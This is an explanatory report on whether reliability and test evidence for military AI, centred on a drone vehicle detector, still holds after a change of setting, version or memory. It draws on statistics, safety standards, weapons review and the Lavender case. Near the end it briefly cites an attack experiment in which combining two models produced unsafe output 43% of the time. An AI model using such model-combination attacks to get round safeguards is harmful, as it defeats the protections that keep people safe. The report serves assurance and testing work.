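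Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that prior knowledge helps substantially in assessing a self-driving car if its design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. A simple, separate mechanism that stops the car might be such a reason. θ = 0.5 is harder to justify for a learned vehicle detector in snow, because nobody can inspect its millions of numerical settings and conclude that it will rarely fail. Good results on held-out data from the hills would help. The assessor must also not count the same evidence twice. If the 50% was based on hearing how well the drone had flown, it already takes the 300 flights into account.

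*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) also uses the method to derive the worst-case probability that software will run without failure over a coming period. A commander planning next month's flights will often find this more useful than a failure rate.

### When a newer system replaces the old one

So far the record has come from the system under review, but the second command is buying version 4 based on version 3's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study this case in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They note that engineers have long used the failure history of older systems to assess mechanical and other hardware, but that software brings its own difficulties. They propose a conservative Bayesian method for assessing a replacement that its buyers believe is better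 than the old system.

Using a command's beliefs about an old system as the prior for a new one can make the command overconfident in the new system, even if it is surely at least as good as the old one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that version 3 fails once in 1,000 missions and a 50% chance that it fails once in 20. If the command gives version 4 the same prior and it then flies 100 missions without failure, confidence that it fails at most once in 100 rises to 99%, because a system that failed once in 20 would almost certainly have failed by then.

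Now suppose that the supplier did improve the bad case, so that version 4 would fail once in 50 missions instead of once in 20. Version 4 is then at least as good as version 3 whichever case is true. Yet after the same 100 clean missions the confidence is only 87%, because a moderately bad system is much more likely than a very bad one to pass 100 missions by luck. So the assessor has to model the belief in improvement itself and cannot simply reuse the old numbers.

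*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) quantifies a related problem, in which a self-driving vehicle moves from one operating setting to another. The assessor starts with 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confidence that the vehicle does no worse in the new setting than in the old. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting and none from the old, worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, which removes roughly a third of the remaining doubt. Further old scenarios add almost nothing, because they cannot show whether the new setting is worse.

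The example is also favourable. Difficult scenarios made up 14% of the old setting and only 9% of the new, which is the reason for the 90%. In the hills the difficult share goes up, so a reviewer would struggle to justify 90% for version 4 there.

Frequent updates make it hard to tell where an old system ends and a new one begins. Waymo kept updating its software during the 51 months of road tests that Zhao and colleagues studied, so they used models in which reliability changes over time. An armed force that patches a detector every month will have flown many slightly different detectors, each with a short record.

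### Rules for crediting service history

Regulators of aircraft and industrial plant have dealt with previously used software for decades, mostly by asking how good the record of its use is. DO-178B, the aviation standard that Ferrell and Ferrell's handbook interprets, treats service history as a continuous period in which software runs in a known environment while someone records its successive failures. The standard makes credit for that history depend on six factors, which the table applies to the detector. The handbook is research, not FAA policy, and neither it nor the standard was written with machine learning in mind.

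| What credit depends on | What the detector's record holds | Value for version 4 in the hills |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Logs that tie every flight to version 3, if the supplier made no quiet changes | Shows good record-keeping, nothing about version 4 |
| Effective problem reporting | Wrong labels that analysts corrected, but no missed vehicles | Partial |
| Stability and maturity of the software | One version for eighteen months, then a new one | Low, because version 4 has no history |
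| Relevance of the environment | Farmland, April to October, ordinary camera | Low |
| Actual error rates | A rate for wrong labels only | A first guess, to check in trials |
| Impact of modifications | Unknown if the supplier retrained the model | None until somebody tests it |

The record would be considerably stronger evidence of how version 3 would perform on the same farmland next spring, though its main gap would be missed vehicles.

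The handbook's worksheets break the six points into dozens of questions, several of which would expose weaknesses in a supplier's evidence. One covers the acceptable error rate and how to calculate it, which must be settled before anyone analyses the history so that nobody can choose a rate to fit the results. Others cover how many copies of the software have a comparable use. Ferrell and Ferrell give an example in which 10,000 copies are in service but only 10 run in conditions like the new ones, so only those 10 should go into the calculation. They also advise caution when the software did a less critical job before, since users may have dismissed as a nuisance a fault that would be dangerous in the new role.

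Two well-known failures in the handbook show that a small change in use can make a system fail, even when its record is genuine evidence of performance in the old role. Engineers reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, including a function that kept running for a launch sequence no longer in use. An error in that function started a chain of events in which the backup processor shut down and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. The Patriot air-defence system had a clock that drifted slightly, which did not matter while crews ran the system for some hours at a time against aircraft. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, it had been running for days to watch for land-launched missiles, and the accumulated drift crippled its ability to intercept one.

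IEC 61508 has a similar route called "proven in use". The standard's six conditions, in an older clause numbering that Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reproduces, are that:

- the earlier conditions of use are the same as the new ones or sufficiently close;
- where they differ in any way, analysis and tests show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough;
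- the claimed failure rates have a sufficient statistical basis;
- the collection of failure data was adequate;
- the assessment takes account of the system's complexity and novelty, its share in reducing the risk and the consequences of a failure;
- the new use stays within the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements.

The detector fails the first condition in the hills, so the second condition applies. The tests it requires are in effect the flights over hidden vehicles that the second command would need anyway. The detector also does badly on novelty and complexity. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), guidance from a body that promotes the standard, usefully adds that the user needs a formal data collection system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. The drone's logs contain only "corrections". For the claim about civilians, labelling a civilian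 truck as military is dangerous and the reverse error is not, so someone would have to sort the corrections before using them.

Phrases like "sufficiently close" leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, criticises this vagueness using an invented example of a temperature sensor. A hundred sensors have logged over half a million hours in a year without a dangerous failure. By the formula above, 300,000 hours would be enough to support a claim of at most one such failure per 100,000 hours. The maker then replaces some discontinued chips with equivalent ones and sells the sensor to a new plant, where brief spells of extreme heat, rare in the old plants, occur every day. Both conditions are within the sensor's specification. But the new chips raise more error signals in the heat, the software runs out of memory to record them, and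 the sensor fails about once a fortnight. In the old plants, operators shut everything down after each hot spell, and the restart cleared the memory before it filled up.

Ladkin concludes that the statistics hold only if the distribution of inputs is identical in the old and new uses and the records include every failure. Taken literally, these conditions would rule out almost any transfer between theatres, since no two months of a war produce the same distribution of inputs. They are still the right benchmark, because the reviewer has to justify each departure from them by other means.

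Aviation and industrial standards differ on whether to estimate software error rates. DO-178B gives no guidance on them, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce results that deserved enough confidence. IEC 61508 gives a formula in an annex, with a warning that only people competent in statistics should use it. Even so, the IEC's technical specification on reused software, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. In a 2022 mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a member of the standards community described nearly universal agreement that the annex "is not enough", but much disagreement about what to add. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, the third edition revises the annex with new explanations and examples, and voting on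 it closed on 13 November 2026.

### What breaks the sums

The most common fault in a record is missing failures. Ferrell and Ferrell list ordinary reasons for this: users don't bother to report, they find a workaround and stop reporting, or the vendor does not want to hear about the same problem twice. If only a share r of failures is recorded, the chance that a mission produces a recorded failure is r × p, so the 95% limit becomes 3/(r × n). If half the failures are reported, 300 clean missions support a limit of 2% instead of 1%, and if one in five is reported, the limit is 5%. Vehicles that the detector missed in the farmland had almost no chance of entering the logs, because analysts checked the boxes it drew and saw nothing to correct where it drew none. For these misses, r is close to zero and the record supports no limit. The Nimrod safety case's figure for fuel leaks has the same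 weakness, though it is easier to notice there.

Crews and commanders also choose their missions. Suppose that 70% of the missions that troops request are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 30% are hard, with a rate of 5%. If the drone flies only the easy ones, it has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure, and the formula then gives a limit of 1%. Over everything the troops asked for, the rate would be

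0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 5% = 1.57%.

A record of past operations can mislead even when nobody has cheated, because it may leave out difficult conditions. A sensible officer keeps an unproven drone on the ground in a snowstorm, most often in the early months when the record is building up. A list of the missions the unit declined, with reasons, would let a reviewer see this gap, but units have little incentive to keep one.

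Strikes raise a harder problem, because often nobody learns what the target was. Suppose commanders ordered 100 strikes on vehicles that the detector had labelled military, and investigators later confirmed 60 of the labels as correct but couldn't reach the other 40 sites. The share of wrong labels among the 100 is then between 0% and 40%, before allowing for chance. Counting all 100 as successes because no one complained would be optimistic. Using only the 60 confirmed cases is better and gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of wrong labels, but it assumes that the 40 unknown cases resemble the rest. They probably don't, because investigators have most trouble reaching enemy-held towns, where civilian vehicles are also likely to be. An analyst's agreement with the detector doesn't establish what the target was either, since a camouflage net that fools the software may also fool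 a person looking at the same picture.

The last assumption is that the missions are independent. If crews flew the 300 missions in 30 blocks of ten, each over the same valley in the same week, the ten flights in a block may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the record contains only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%. Real records lie somewhere between 30 and 300, and it is difficult to say where. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". A sceptical assessor can use his version of conservative Bayesian inference without assuming independence, but the results are more cautious.

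This mistake is easy to make with large fleets because their flights add up quickly. Fifty drones that each fly once a day complete 15,000 flights in 300 days, and if none fails, 3/n gives a limit of 0.02% per flight. But all fifty run the same software, so a weakness in it can lose the commander all fifty detectors on the same day. If the enemy uses a new kind of net that defeats every copy on one day in 1,000, on average, the average failure rate is 0.1% per flight, five times the calculated limit. The fleet would still have a 74% chance of getting through the 300 days without a failure. The correct sample size is therefore 300 days, which gives a limit of 1% per day.

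## Which kinds of evidence should count in a review or a purchase?

In its bid to sell version 4 of the detector to the second command, a supplier might include a brochure, a benchmark score, laboratory results and a film of a simulated flight along with the flight record. How much each item should count depends on whether it fits the intended use, whether its producers were independent of the seller, whether the buyer can trace it to a particular version, and whether anyone looked for contrary results and kept them.

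Fit usually matters most. In the hills, the detector's expected find rate dropped from 93% to 85.5% only because more vehicles were under cover. Independence depends on who chose, ran and scored the test, and what they stood to gain from a good result. Traceability covers the camera and confidence cut-off as well as the version number, because a buyer who changes any of these is using a different product from the one that was tested.

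Contrary results are easy to overlook because a reader cannot see that a result is missing. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 85% and its supplier runs ten tests of 100 vehicles each. The best of the ten will typically show a rate of about 90% by chance alone. If the supplier reports only that test, the buyer will be misled even though the result is real. To guard against this, a buyer can ask for the test plan, the date the supplier wrote it, and a list of every run.

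### How the common kinds of evidence compare

A supplier's unsupported claim fails the test of independence and usually the other tests too. It is mainly useful as a commitment, if the buyer writes it into the contract. Admissions of weakness deserve more trust than favorable claims, because a supplier gains nothing by conceding that version 4 performs badly in snow. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends two documents in which developers can make such admissions. A model card describes the type of model, its intended uses and its known shortcomings, and a data card describes where the training data came from and how the developers processed it. Both help testers decide where to look for problems.

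A public benchmark score is more independent if an outside laboratory ran the test, but the test seldom matches the intended use. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard test for all vehicles. They argue that a score on generic tasks likewise can't support a claim about a system for finding targets. The second command could still reasonably use a benchmark to cut a list of twenty detectors to five, since a detector that struggles with clear public pictures will probably struggle with nets.

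Developmental tests take place while engineers are still changing the system. They are partly meant to find faults, so they are good at turning up contrary results. But the supplier may deliver a different build from the one tested. There is also a statistical problem. To save money, testers often use a method called design of experiments. They might test the detector at all twenty combinations of five flying heights and four light levels, then estimate its performance everywhere in between.

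The estimate assumes that performance changes smoothly between test points. According to the Department of Defense, learned models often break this assumption because a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. The estimate then makes the system look more predictable than it is and misses its worst behaviour. Engineers know from physics to expect trouble with an aircraft near the speed of sound, but for most learned models no theory predicts where trouble will occur, and it can occur anywhere in the normal range of use. The department therefore expects testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately, possibly by different methods.

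Simulation lets testers create thousands of snowfalls and know the right answer in each, but the results are meaningful only if somebody has compared the simulator with reality. Suppose the detector finds 92% of vehicles under simulated nets. The command then flies 50 passes over its own trucks under real nets, and the detector finds them on 35 (70%). The command should set aside all the simulated results for nets until someone has corrected the simulator. If the same supplier built the detector and the simulator, both may reflect the same wrong idea of what a net looks like.

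A red team is a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail. The Department of Defense recommends using one to find failures between the points of an ordinary test plan, with each result determining what the team tries next. Software can automate the search, but the available tools must run in an officially accredited simulator. Red-team results show that a failure is possible, not how often it will happen in service. If a team paints 200 patterns on truck roofs and 30 of them hide the truck from the detector, the result proves that an enemy can hide a truck with paint. It doesn't mean the detector will miss 15% of trucks in service, because the team kept varying whatever worked. Finding no failures proves much less, and how much it proves depends on the team's skill, time and access.

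In an operational test, the people who will use the delivered system try it in conditions close to those of service. For the second command, this means its own crews and analysts working full shifts over the hills in winter. Such a test can do well on all four counts, but it is limited in size. A few weeks of flying cover only the weather of those weeks, and rare failures may not occur in that time.

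None of this establishes whether the detector improves on what the command already does. For that, the command has to compare the same task with and without it. It could divide its analysts at random into two groups and give both the same footage at the same pace, with only one group seeing the detector's boxes. Suppose that analysts alone find 80% of the vehicles and the detector alone finds 85%. If their misses were independent, together they would find

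1 − (0.20 × 0.15) = 97%.

In the trial, the group with the detector finds only 88%, because the analysts stop searching wherever it draws no box. The detector adds eight percentage points instead of seventeen, and testing the software alone would not have revealed this shortfall.

Field records can be excellent evidence if the version and the use stay the same and somebody recorded the failures. The Department of Defense wants programmes to keep a learned system's whole reliability history, because the average time between failures does not show how unpredictable its errors are in timing and size.

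The table ranks the evidence for one claim, that version 4 will work well enough in the hills. It assumes that the command runs the first two tests itself.

| Evidence, strongest first | Fits the hills | Independent of the seller | Traceable to version 4 | Failures sought and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test | Yes, for the weather it covers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the command places the vehicles and counts the misses |
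| Same task with and without the detector | Yes, if the footage comes from the hills | Yes | Yes | Common failures only |
| Developmental tests | Partly | Depends on who ran them | Only if the build matches | Usually |
| Red team | Yes, if it copies local enemy methods | Depends on who hired it | Usually | Yes, but gives no failure rate |
| Simulation | Only as far as real flights confirm | Often not | Usually | Only if testers search for them |
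| Flight record from the farmland | Little | Partly | No | Wrong labels but not missed vehicles |
| Public benchmark score | Little | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Supplier's claim | Unknown | No | Sometimes | No |

The ranking would change if the claim were different. If the first command wanted to keep flying version 3 over the same farmland, the flight record would rank near the top. The ranking also applies mainly to favorable evidence. A failure that the command can reproduce counts in full, even if it was first reported in a low-cost simulation or a competitor's brochure.

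### The Pentagon's test guidance and its status

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office divided testing into four levels, which CDAO (2024) calls frameworks. Model tests cover the software and its data. Tests of the human side cover the analysts' trust in the system and their mental workload. Integration tests check that the detector works with the drone and its data links, and operational tests check performance in realistic scenarios. A buyer can sort a supplier's evidence by these levels, and will often find plenty about the model but very little about the analysts.

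Both documents appear to be current, but neither has the force of a directive. The guidebook came out nine months after the frameworks and devotes a section to them. The office's announcement of the frameworks was still online in July 2026, but it did not specify whether testers must follow them. No replacement for either seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The guidebook was meant as a first release, and the department described the testing of generative AI, such as chatbots, as still in its infancy.

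Under Directive 3000.09, which governs the US Department of Defense's senior review of autonomous weapons, officials must check the test plans before formal development begins. The plans must be able to show that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and the depth of testing must match the harm that an unintended attack could do. Before fielding, a second review checks that the testing was adequate and complete, and requires a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct faults. Old evidence can help a programme through the second review, but results from another theatre do not amount to the test plan for the new one that the first review requires.

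### What a weapons reviewer has to learn from tests

Suppose the army now connects the detector to a munition and removes the analyst's check. The lawyer who reviews this weapon needs different information from the officer who buys it. The officer may be able to decide from a 90% find rate whether the munition is worth its price, but the lawyer mainly wants to know what happens to everything else on the road.

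The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited", and bases it on the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. To anticipate these effects, a reviewer needs the blast radius and also results that only trials of the whole weapon can supply, such as how long it searches, over what area, and what it does when it loses its target. Testers could cut the radio link halfway through an attack and record whether the weapon breaks off.

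The reviewer also needs to know which mistakes the weapon makes. Suppose a test includes 500 civilian vehicles and the software labels 20 of them military, an error rate of 4%. Of those 20, 15 are tractors towing trailers, and the test contained only 30 such tractors. The error rate is then 50% for tractors and about 1% for the other 470 vehicles. If a third of the civilian traffic at harvest time consists of tractors with trailers, the expected rate is

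1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 1% = about 17%.

Thirty tractors is a small sample, but enough to show the problem. A reviewer who saw only the 4% figure could have approved the munition for use in a valley in September, while a reviewer with the breakdown could restrict it to other places or months, or send it back.

Sensors cannot detect some of the differences that determine whether an object is a military objective. A tank is one by its nature, and a camera may recognise it in almost any light. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its ordinary route, but it looks the same throughout, so tests on pictures of buses can't show whether a system can tell when a bus is a military objective. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also wants to ban those that target people, partly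 because a weapon may fail to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering.

Finally, the reviewer has to set out which changes will require a new review. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), suggests reviewing any modification that significantly affects a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets. Retraining the detector would meet that description, and so would lowering its confidence cut-off, which takes seconds and leaves the code unchanged. If the reviewer records the tested cut-off as a condition of approval, the next lawyer can check whether it has changed.

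### What the November 2026 conference decided

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 states have ratified. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without binding rules on autonomous weapons, and therefore none on how to test them. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

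States have agreed on a set of elements in a report that the experts adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair presented the report in the session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and the group recommended that the conference endorse the elements. Press accounts do not make clear whether the conference did.

The wording on evidence changed during the year. In the December 2025 draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews, and testing should include realistic simulations. Early in 2026, some participants complained that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The July draft included that language again, along with testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to the ICRC. A Turkish statement in a machine-made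 United Nations transcript suggests that the paragraph on legal reviews said "must" on the day of adoption. Türkiye insisted that the word reflected only obligations each state already had. Austria later said that a few delegations had pushed through late deletions, so the adopted text may not include all of the July wording on testing.

On that last day, the chair explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a munition with an analyst's check that crews can switch off would probably count as an autonomous weapon. A reviewer would then need test results for the weapon without the check, even if the army promised always to use it.

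Each state currently decides for itself how much test evidence is enough, though states compare methods voluntarily. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a third expert meeting on the subject, which Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025.

### The 90% sample and the Lavender system

The best-known public account of a sample check before wartime use concerns an Israeli system called Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and at its peak it had marked some 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand. They judged that about 90% correctly identified the person's affiliation with Hamas,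 and the army then authorised much wider use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli military rejected this description, telling journalists that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the database is a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. As far as is publicly known, the military has not released the sample or any accuracy figure of its own.

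If the officers' account is right, the check was better than no check or a supplier's brochure. A random sample is the proper way to estimate how many names on a list are wrong. If 270 of 300 sampled names were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the list's accuracy would run from about 86% to 93%, which is fairly precise. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

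But the estimate holds only for the list from which the staff drew the sample. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a list of 10,000 names are correct. The army then lowers the threshold, which adds another 10,000 names, of which 60% are correct. Accuracy over the whole list is now 75%, and the staff could not have learned this from the earlier sample. People also change phones and addresses, so a list can become less accurate even if nobody changes the software.

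The sample's result also depended on what the staff counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas is a broader category than being a lawful target, since the organisation also ran a civil administration. A source told Abraham that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers as operatives. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted the same mistakes as successes. The staff also could not tell from the sample whether the person was at the address when the bomb fell, who else was there, or how many of the wrong names a later check would catch. The two accounts differ most on that later check. An independent examination of each target could remove many errors, but a 20-second check that the target is a man would remove only the women.

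The proposed rules on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered Lavender, because on both accounts people approved the attacks. But the example shows why a reviewer needs more than an honest test result. On the officers' account, the army checked Lavender for errors, found them in about one case in ten, and used it anyway.

### The dispute over safety thresholds

Sampling cannot determine whether one error in ten is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, argue that AI developers have begun to decide this themselves, and do it badly. In established safety engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. Engineers turn that into a threshold, and a safety case must then show that the system meets it. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power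 of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought technical experts should calculate risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the vocabulary of safety cases without following the steps in order. They cite Google DeepMind's safety framework for its most advanced models, in which a safety case helps to set the target that the model must meet. They argue that a safety case should instead show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. Other companies claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or attaching a probability. A military officer who sees the words "safety case" may assume that the system meets defence standards when nobody has tested it against any. As a military example, Khlaaf and Myers West cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group on generative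 AI, which they say evaluated general capabilities when it should have applied existing safety procedures.

They illustrate an established threshold with the four safety integrity levels. At SIL 1, the lowest, a protective function may fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when it is needed, and at SIL 4 on 0.001% to 0.01%. The levels apply to electronics, so they allow only a rough comparison with the detector. The detector's main protection is the analyst, who in the earlier example missed 5% of the wrong labels over the farmland and 15% in the hills. The 5% rate would fall within SIL 1, and the 15% rate would be too high for any level.

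One argument for newer methods of testing AI is that the older ones have serious limits. The Department of Defense concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and ordinary statistical designs can make such a component look safer than it is. Demonstrating even the most lenient failure rate within SIL 4, 0.01%, takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, and a detector that changes every month is unlikely to accumulate that many between updates. People also use general models for tasks that nobody listed in advance. Even the developers of ChatGPT were somewhat surprised that it could write computer programs, and a test based on a list of requirements would not have covered that ability. Broad capability tests and red-teaming can find such unexpected abilities, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive when combined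 with systematic safety thinking.

Their objection is strongest against companies that treat a red-team exercise as proof of safety. It applies less to the Pentagon's guidebook, which presents red-teaming as a way to find worst-case failures in a particular system, much like the stress testing they recommend. Similarly, Google DeepMind wrote its framework for severe risks from its own models and never offered it as a standard for weapons, but there is a danger that a defence buyer will treat it as one.

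Under either side's methods, someone still has to choose the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a substitute, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They seem right about whether a system is safe enough, but a commander who has to search the hills tonight also needs to know whether analysts do better with the detector or without it, and only a comparison with human performance can show that. The second command should therefore run the comparison. Before any trial, it should also decide how many wrong labels may reach a commander and have the person accountable for the risk sign the figure. If the limit is 5 in every 1,000 boxes, the 15 calculated earlier for the hills is too many, even if the analysts would do worse on their own.

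## When does old evidence stop applying?

Suppose version 4 passes its trials in the hills, and in March the second command approves it. The results describe the detector, the drone and the enemy as they were that month. A change of mission reopens the safety case, but four other things can also put the results out of date by autumn. The supplier may update the model. Somebody may change the software or equipment around it, such as the video link or the confidence cut-off. The enemy may adapt. And some newer AI systems accumulate memory as they work, so their behaviour can change even if nobody deliberately alters anything.

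Version records, if somebody keeps them, show updates to an AI system and changes to nearby software. The version number stays the same when a new kind of camouflage net appears or the system's memory grows, so a command that retests only after updates will miss both.

### A model update on familiar ground

The effect of an update is easiest to see when nothing else changes. The first command still flies version 3 over the farmland and now receives version 4 for the same drone, camera and analysts. The update affects the five claims in its old safety case differently.

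| Claim | After the update | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The detector cannot send commands to the flight controls | Survives if the connection is the same | Inspect the connection |
| The drone flies safely between 0 and 35 °C | Survives if version 4 draws no more power | Measure power and heat on the ground |
| The detector finds at least 90% of vehicles | Retest | Run both versions on the same pictures |
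| At most 4% of the detector's labels are wrong | Retest | The same pictures |
| Analysts correct at least 95% of wrong labels | Retest | Short timed trial |

A larger model may heat the processor more on a hot day and drain the battery sooner, so the temperature claim may no longer hold, even if it seems safe to carry over. The claim about the analysts needs a retest even if version 4 makes fewer mistakes. After eighteen months with version 3, the analysts know, for example, that it mistakes hay bales for trucks, so they double-check any truck it reports beside a barn. Version 4 may make mistakes in places they have learned not to check.

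The 1,000 old test pictures were of little use for the hills, but they still match the setting here. The command should compare the two versions picture by picture. If version 4 finds 945 vehicles and version 3 found 930, version 4 may have found 40 that version 3 missed and missed 25 that version 3 found. If 18 of those 25 are minibuses, the detector has become worse at finding traffic that a commander needs to know about before a strike, even though its overall score has risen. The comparison means little if the supplier trained version 4 on these pictures.

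### Changes outside the model

A new video link that compresses pictures more heavily can blur small vehicles, and the detector will then miss them even though its own files have not changed. To notice changes like the new link, a command needs a list of everything that was on the drone during the test.

New American rules may help with this. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a list of components, called a software bill of materials, for both custom and commercial software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Before each flight, a unit could compare the list for the tested software with the list for the fielded software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.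 That rule concerns AI used as a programming tool, so it might not cover the model on the drone. A list of components also leaves out settings such as the confidence cut-off, which need a separate record.

If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the buyer may not learn of a change. The White House, in its June memorandum, tells national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define "materially". Retraining would surely count, but a supplier could argue that a small change to the instructions sent with every request does not.

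Neither these records nor the flight logs, which leave out vehicles the drone missed, will show that the enemy has bought better nets. The command has to check for this directly, for instance by placing 50 of its own vehicles under captured nets each month and flying the drone over them.

If the detector normally finds 85% of such vehicles, it should find 42 or 43. The command could raise an alarm at 37 or fewer, which would give a false alarm in about 3% of months. If new nets cut the true rate to 60%, the check has a 99% chance of raising the alarm, but if they cut it only to 80%, the chance is 19%. A monthly check of this size will detect a large drop but usually miss a slow decline, unless the command also combines the results of several months.

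### Systems that remember

The detector processes each picture separately, so yesterday's pictures don't affect today's results. Earlier inputs can affect later decisions if the command adds a language-model assistant that reads intelligence reports, decides which valley the drone should search next and keeps notes from shift to shift. Such an assistant is an agentic system, meaning one that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often memory. Simpler software can also become less accurate without an update, as the Patriot's drifting clock did at Dhahran.

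Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence current test methods can justify in agentic AI that helps commanders plan and direct forces. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices, counting a practice only if the source made clear what to examine, when, and against what criterion. After also interviewing about a dozen specialists, they identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices rely on, and sorted them into four groups. For three of the groups, they derived a total of ten narrower claims that an assurance case might still support if the methods mature.

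| Group | What established tests assume | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample them; they know the inputs in advance; the connected tools and platforms are fixed | The system has a delimited role and context; evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan behind an acceptable answer; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen |
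| Stability | Repeated trials come from one stable process; evidence holds until a declared change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell changed behaviour from noise; they can trace its cause and judge whether it was warranted; corrections reach all the relevant memory in time |
| Composability | Parts that testers examined separately remain a reliable guide to the whole | Testers re-establish confidence in the whole assembly; they can observe what agents pass to one another; they can trace failures and how errors spread; they detect and characterise unplanned behaviour |
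| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | None assessed |

Richard and colleagues conclude that agentic systems weaken all eight assumptions, and that this damages the argument before it damages the evidence. Moving the detector to the hills had the same effect, but that change was obvious. The assistant in use in June has only added three months of notes since its March trials, and somebody has to explain why the March results still apply to it. A file can contain every required test report but lack that explanation, and a reviewer who checks only that the reports are there will not notice that it is missing.

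Buyers who combine products from several suppliers cannot rely on the assumption about composability. The researchers cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that testing two components separately does not establish that they are safe together.

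### A picture passed from watch to watch

The researchers use "evidence currency" to mean the assumption that a test result stays valid until somebody declares a change. This assumption fails in one of their scenarios, where an agentic system uses radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports to maintain a shared picture of the sea around a naval task group. The system carries this picture, including its own inferences, from one watch to the next without marking which entries are observations.

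During a night watch, for example, the system might infer from a contact's slow speed that it is a fishing boat. The officer who takes over in the morning sees a fishing boat on the screen and cannot tell that it was inferred rather than observed. The system may also stop looking in that direction because it has recorded the contact as identified. The software has not changed, so existing practice does not call for a retest. Freezing the memory as it was during certification would keep the old results valid, but the system would no longer carry information from one watch to the next, which is what it was bought to do.

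Before testers attribute a change in behaviour to an agent's memory, they need to know how much its behaviour varies anyway. Each step in an agent's work feeds into the next, so small differences can grow. If a task takes 30 steps and each has a 5% chance of going a different way, only about 21% of runs will follow the usual path to the end. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the spread of results, called run-to-run variance, by repeating the same task many times with the model, settings, tools and starting memory held fixed.

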